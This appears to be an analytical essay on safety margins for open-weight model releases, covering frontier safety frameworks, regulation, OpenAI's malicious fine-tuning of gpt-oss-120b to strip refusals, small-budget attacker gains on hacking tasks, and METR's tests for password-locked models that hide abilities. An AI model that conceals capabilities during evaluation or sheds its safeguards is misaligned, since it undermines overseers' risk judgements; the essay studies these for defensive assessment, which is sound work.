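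Google can also change the buffer. If progress is faster than expected, it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold if a model sets off an alert but Google judges it to be far from the critical level. This is reasonable for a company that will test the model again, but a developer can't make such adjustments after an open release.

OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework explained that safeguards for stronger models would need more planning and coordination. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and its own findings about Astra.

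### What outside assessors and the law ask for

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scores twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI says that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and that companies should update their safeguards when outside conditions change, for instance when scaffolding improves, even if the model stays the same.

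The companies did badly. Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18.

| Area | Median score | Best score any company achieved, criterion by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing and evaluating risk (includes thresholds) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risk (includes continuous monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| All areas | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied every good practice in the industry would still score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, the area where a margin would belong. That is the lowest such maximum among the four areas SaferAI graded. SaferAI suggests that risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing, which agrees with Anthropic's reason for dropping its buffer. SaferAI graded whether a policy contains a commitment, without judging how good the commitment is, and it did so before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

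SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the changes. Anthropic did publish its reasons for removing the sixfold buffer, but outsiders can't check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold as easily as they could check whether a company had kept to a factor of six.

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. SaferAI notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical margin would be easier to enforce than a promise of an adequate buffer, so companies may have a reason not to publish a number. OpenAI wrote a separate public document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for specific regulatory obligations.

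The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin in their criteria for accepting a systemic risk. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the model and the tests, including, for example, improvements in capability after the assessment and tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability. These two examples correspond to the two allowances in a post-release margin. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

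The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a compute threshold to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on legal duties for it. They generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, the threshold is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

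Almost all the enhancements described so far use much less compute, including Minerva's further training at about 10 per cent. The Commission's test assigns responsibility rather than measuring danger, so someone could make an open model far more capable without becoming a provider who must assess the result. The original developer's assessment therefore has to anticipate such changes, which makes the size of its safety margin more important.

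### Open weights under these policies

Google is the clearest case of a company that both publishes open-weight models, the Gemma family, and has a detailed safety framework. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google deems a model acceptable to deploy if it has not reached any of the framework's capability levels. The rule does not require a larger margin below those levels for open-weight releases.

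For a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, Google normally requires strong security to prevent theft of the weights. It can waive that requirement if it judges the benefits of an open release to outweigh the risks. It must still find the remaining risk of harm acceptable, and it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This judgement about marginal risk does not use a numerical margin.

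Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do, and that tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to work harder on the problem than Google does. That assumption is weaker for open models, because many groups can work on published weights for years and their combined effort could eventually exceed Google's.

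Anthropic took a stricter position in 2023. It measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom in which each developer excused itself by pointing to the others. Its third safety level covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic could have released weights at that level only if a modified version of the model withstood experts' attempts to misuse it, which the company thought might be impossible because fine-tuning can remove safeguards easily. The rule would have blocked most releases above the threshold, but it did not specify how far below the threshold a releasable model should be.

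METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies. The earliest of these policies used compute multipliers to schedule testing, but their developers have since moved towards case-by-case judgement. To assess the risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could by fine-tuning it, rather than relying on its twofold compute interval.

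## Measuring the worst case before release

A developer can skip most of the steps needed to turn a published multiplier into a margin by improving its own model as a capable attacker would, then testing the result. The danger test measures the improvement directly in points, so the developer doesn't need to estimate a scaling curve. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025.

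### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b

Developers of earlier open-weight models often judged misuse risk by how reliably a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before testing it, a method they call "malicious fine-tuning".

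The researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement-learning methods, which few outsiders could match. They did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that ability to be far from a dangerous level.

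One round of training removed nearly all refusals while largely preserving the model's general ability. The team then trained the model further in biology, with a web browser, and on hacking challenges, with a command line. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, and in biology also with three open models: DeepSeek R1 (the May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

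| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical biological knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |
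| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The clearest change was on the long-form biology questions. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. But the fine-tuned model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's version of that test requires short written answers, so its expert score of 54 per cent is not comparable with the 79 per cent in METR's template.

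A compute multiplier could not have captured the jump on the long-form questions, because a larger model trained to refuse would also score 0 and never match the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser.

The released model never refused the hacking tests, and the browser rarely helped with them. The extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, added at most four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which earlier training had addressed as far as it could.

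More attempts could substitute for better training. The team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level set. An attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The one-point lead over o3 on practical biological knowledge doesn't match the 1.2-point shortfall that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports. The two figures may be for different versions of the model.

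### How OpenAI reached its decision

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. Because the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally scored below o3, OpenAI inferred that it was below High too. OpenAI also found that existing open models could do nearly as much in biology, and both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

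The comparison with o3 avoids having to turn "High" into a test score, but it doesn't show how far o3 was from the threshold. The distance may have been small, since in July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A developer that uses a reference model this way hasn't measured its margin, so later improvements could use it up without anyone noticing.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger effort might have drawn out more capability. Their training data were small and incomplete, and their scaffolds were basic. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from pre-training and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. The team found that gpt-oss-120b was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. They took this to suggest that an attacker might not gain much by adding biology data back,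 but they list additional pre-training as something that could still raise the score. The team did not try it, so the measured worst case excludes the kind of further training that gave Minerva its largest gains.

### What a small budget can add

The assumed attacker's budget can also be much smaller than seven figures. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) allowed a simulated attacker eight hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. Within that budget, and without a stronger model or outside help, the attacker's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40 per cent relative to a baseline of 58 per cent, a gain of at least 23 percentage points.

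At the same price, a million dollars would buy more than 27,000 times as much computing. OpenAI's much larger assumed budget produced almost no gain in hacking, but the two baselines differ. Wei and colleagues measured their baseline on a single attempt and counted the benefit of further attempts as part of the gain, while OpenAI's hacking scores already allowed twelve attempts. The Princeton-led team also used an older and smaller open model, and its puzzles came from a competition for high-school students.

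So neither percentage works as a general allowance for hacking. A developer that adds 40 per cent to a score that already includes repeated attempts counts the same gain twice. The test set also had only 36 puzzles, so each one was worth almost 3 points.

The budget figure also depends on whether the attacker can try again. Someone working on a local copy of a program can reset it after each failure, but a live system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget helped much less when the attacker had only one chance. They recommend assessing the two situations separately and raising the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving.

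California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a model fine-tuned within a specified amount of compute as a derivative covered by the same rules as the original. A developer could use a legal limit like this as its testing budget, although attackers would have no reason to stay within it.

### Which remaining failures count as easy to fix

Some failures always remain when the testing budget runs out, and the worst-case score depends on how testers count them. METR's guidelines separate failures that another team could easily remove from those that may reflect the limits of the model. Testers make their improvements on practice tasks, then run the final test on different tasks.

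| Kind of failure | Examples | What testers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Refusing on ethical grounds; a software bug that cuts off the instructions; stopping early with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out; relying on one tool too much | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |
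| Real | Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept; losing track of earlier information | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then leave any remaining failures in the score |

A failure caused by a bug in the software around the model is always spurious. A failure in the model's behaviour is spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and the model consistently errs in the same direction. For example, a little training can probably correct a model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty is harder to correct.

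OpenAI reports that in its hacking tests, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave up early and guessed. Testers following METR's rules would probably count this failure as spurious. The model also abandoned promising approaches, which they would class as a trade-off. Assuming both problems were fixed would raise the model's score. But the failures persisted even though OpenAI had already trained the model on hacking challenges, which weakens the case for calling them easy to fix. Two careful teams could give the same model different worst-case scores by classifying its failures differently.

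METR presents the categories as informed guesses. It had not run a full evaluation with them or shown by experiment that failures divide up this way. Among other checks on the procedure, it suggests that testers apply it to a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether their methods recover the ability. If they don't, the same methods could miss an ability that a model conceals for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes this check more important.

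At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that any safety margin they calculated is large enough. METR recommends checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with the performance people eventually achieve. The second check would give direct evidence of how much margin to leave for later methods.

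### Tests and proposals from 2026

Other developers have adopted parts of OpenAI's approach. Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling in July 2026 and opened the model to fine-tuning on Tinker, its customisation service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the tests behind the decision: internal evaluations, early access for four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests.

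The fine-tuned versions gave no new help on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and performed about as well as existing open models. This test was narrower than OpenAI's, because the company removed refusals but, as far as it says, did not train the model to excel in dangerous fields. The company gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far Inkling was from a danger threshold. An open-weight developer that relies on such a test needs a wider allowance, because the test misses gains that specialist training could already produce.

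*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before open release. It recommends that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it. It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, but gives no figure for the difference.

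A skilled attacker's budget matters even if most people who might misuse a model have very little money. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer that tests against an attacker with a $1,000 budget would miss this risk. The most capable likely attacker is therefore a better basis for the test than the typical one.

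*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* calls for developers to state the attacker's skills, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial plan in advance. This would stop a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing an uncomfortable score, and make different developers' results easier to compare.

Developers can also learn more by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines proposes a stage in which outsiders can fine-tune a model while the developer still hosts it and can revoke access. This could test the developer's worst-case estimate, because many users would try methods that its own testers had not considered.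 The developer would learn less about misuse, since monitored users are unlikely to attempt the most dangerous applications openly.

### Direct testing compared with a compute margin

A worst-case test measures the capability of concern on the model being released. The developer doesn't need to assume that a gain on maths problems will carry over to virology, or that GPT-3's scaling curve describes a model trained six years later. The developer also doesn't need a composability exponent to estimate the effect of combined enhancements, because the testers apply them together and measure the score.

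The test also detects gains that have no compute equivalent. OpenAI's hacking tests showed that one expensive method produced almost no gain, which a margin based on the 2023 survey could not have reflected. Tests can therefore justify a smaller or larger allowance for known methods.

Direct testing costs much more than looking up a multiplier. Wallace and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training on the comparison models, and a small company may not have the staff to do it even once. A weak team may also fail to improve a model that a more skilled team could improve. A published multiplier draws on results from many laboratories, so a developer with a weak testing team might sensibly use it to check its own result.

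Even the best team with the largest budget can't test a method that doesn't exist yet. METR's GPT-4 experiment, for example, was run too early to include reasoning training. A low worst-case score therefore supports release only to the extent that the testers' methods, skill and budget resemble those of future attackers.

### A measured score plus an allowance for later methods

The strengths of the two approaches can be combined in one rule:

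W + A < T

Here W is the highest score that testers can reach within a stated budget, A is an allowance for methods developed later, and T is the danger threshold. Existing enhancements belong in W because the developer can measure them, so only A has to be forecast.

In the invented example used earlier, the model scored 30 and the threshold was 60. If adversarial fine-tuning and a better scaffold raise the score to 42, 18 of the original 30 points of headroom remain for later methods. On a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, those 18 points are equivalent to about 32 times the training compute, compared with 316 times before the test. At Lifland and colleagues' central rate, later methods would use up the remaining headroom in a year and a half. This would take about two and a half years at their low rate and just under one year at their high rate.

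Those rates come from enhancements to many different models, so they are a weak basis for A. Re-testing frozen weights would give better evidence. A research group could take an open model published in 2024, measure its worst-case score on the danger test, and repeat the test each year with the best new methods and the same budget. If the score rose from 42 to 47 after one year and to 55 after two, the two-year gain would be 13 points. This measures the quantity the developer needs without first converting gains into training compute.

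The tasks must stay private, because a later fine-tuning dataset might contain published answers. OpenAI's troubleshooting test is a useful example, because experts wrote down protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Researchers should also include models that already had reasoning training, because early models had easier gains left to make. Even with these precautions, testing three or four models over a few years would leave wide uncertainty.

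Developers can use past jumps as a rough check on an average yearly rate. A developer that expects one more invention as large as reasoning training while its weights are in use could set A at around 15 points on a biology test, close to o1's gains over GPT-4o. The 18 points of headroom in the example would just cover this. Progress of this kind comes in steps, so a developer that uses only the average from years without a jump would set the allowance too low.

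A second testing team can show how much the first one missed. If the first team reaches 42 and the second reaches 46, the developer should use 46 as W, and the 4-point difference suggests that a third team might do better. Strictly, this shortfall concerns what today's methods can achieve, but a developer that can't hire another team has to cover it in A.

Gains from later teacher models could be tested separately. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on successful hacking solutions from an internal precursor to o3 and found no improvement. This suggests that a teacher of about that strength offers little gain on those tasks. Researchers could repeat the experiment as stronger teachers appear and record when gpt-oss-120b starts to improve.

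Until someone collects this evidence, the developer can use a compute multiplier for the remainder, but the multiplier should represent only future progress. An error in the multiplier then affects less of the margin. In the example, measurement accounts for 12 of the 30 points between the original score and the threshold, and the other 18 depend on a forecast.

Some dangers can't be measured with a single score. If the threshold is a judgement about whether novices could carry out an attack, the developer can still compare the best available version of the model with the evidence for that judgement and state how much later improvement it assumed. This allowance is less precise than one based on a score, but outsiders can see whether the developer made one.

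### Comparing a release with models already available

OpenAI and Thinking Machines also asked whether their models would add much to what people could already download. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that developers and governments should judge greater openness by its marginal risk relative to existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies. Unlike a post-release margin, this comparison doesn't estimate how much the model will improve after release.

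The models used for comparison also need worst-case testing. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but tested the three other open models without that training. They note that this underestimates what the other models can do, which makes gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous by comparison. That error is on the side of caution, but a developer that compared its own untuned model with a rival that someone had already modified would make its own model look less dangerous by comparison.

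Closed models are a poor substitute for open ones in this comparison. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse harmful requests as an upper estimate of what attackers could get by evading o3's safeguards. OpenAI can block people who try to evade them, so a downloadable model with the same test scores could still increase the risk.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on a danger test with a threshold of 60, and each new release scores 4 points more than the last. No release adds much, but the eighth scores 62, which is above the threshold. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which a release is acceptable.

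The baseline also depends on what other companies decide. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for open release, and observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If developers rely only on marginal risk, the least cautious one effectively sets the baseline for the rest.

A marginal comparison can still inform a release decision. If a model fails the combined rule but equally capable open models already exist, withholding it may prevent little harm. The model would still lack an adequate safety margin, so the case for releasing it would rest on the limited effect of withholding it. Publishing the result of the combined rule separately from the marginal comparison would let readers see which one the decision depends on.
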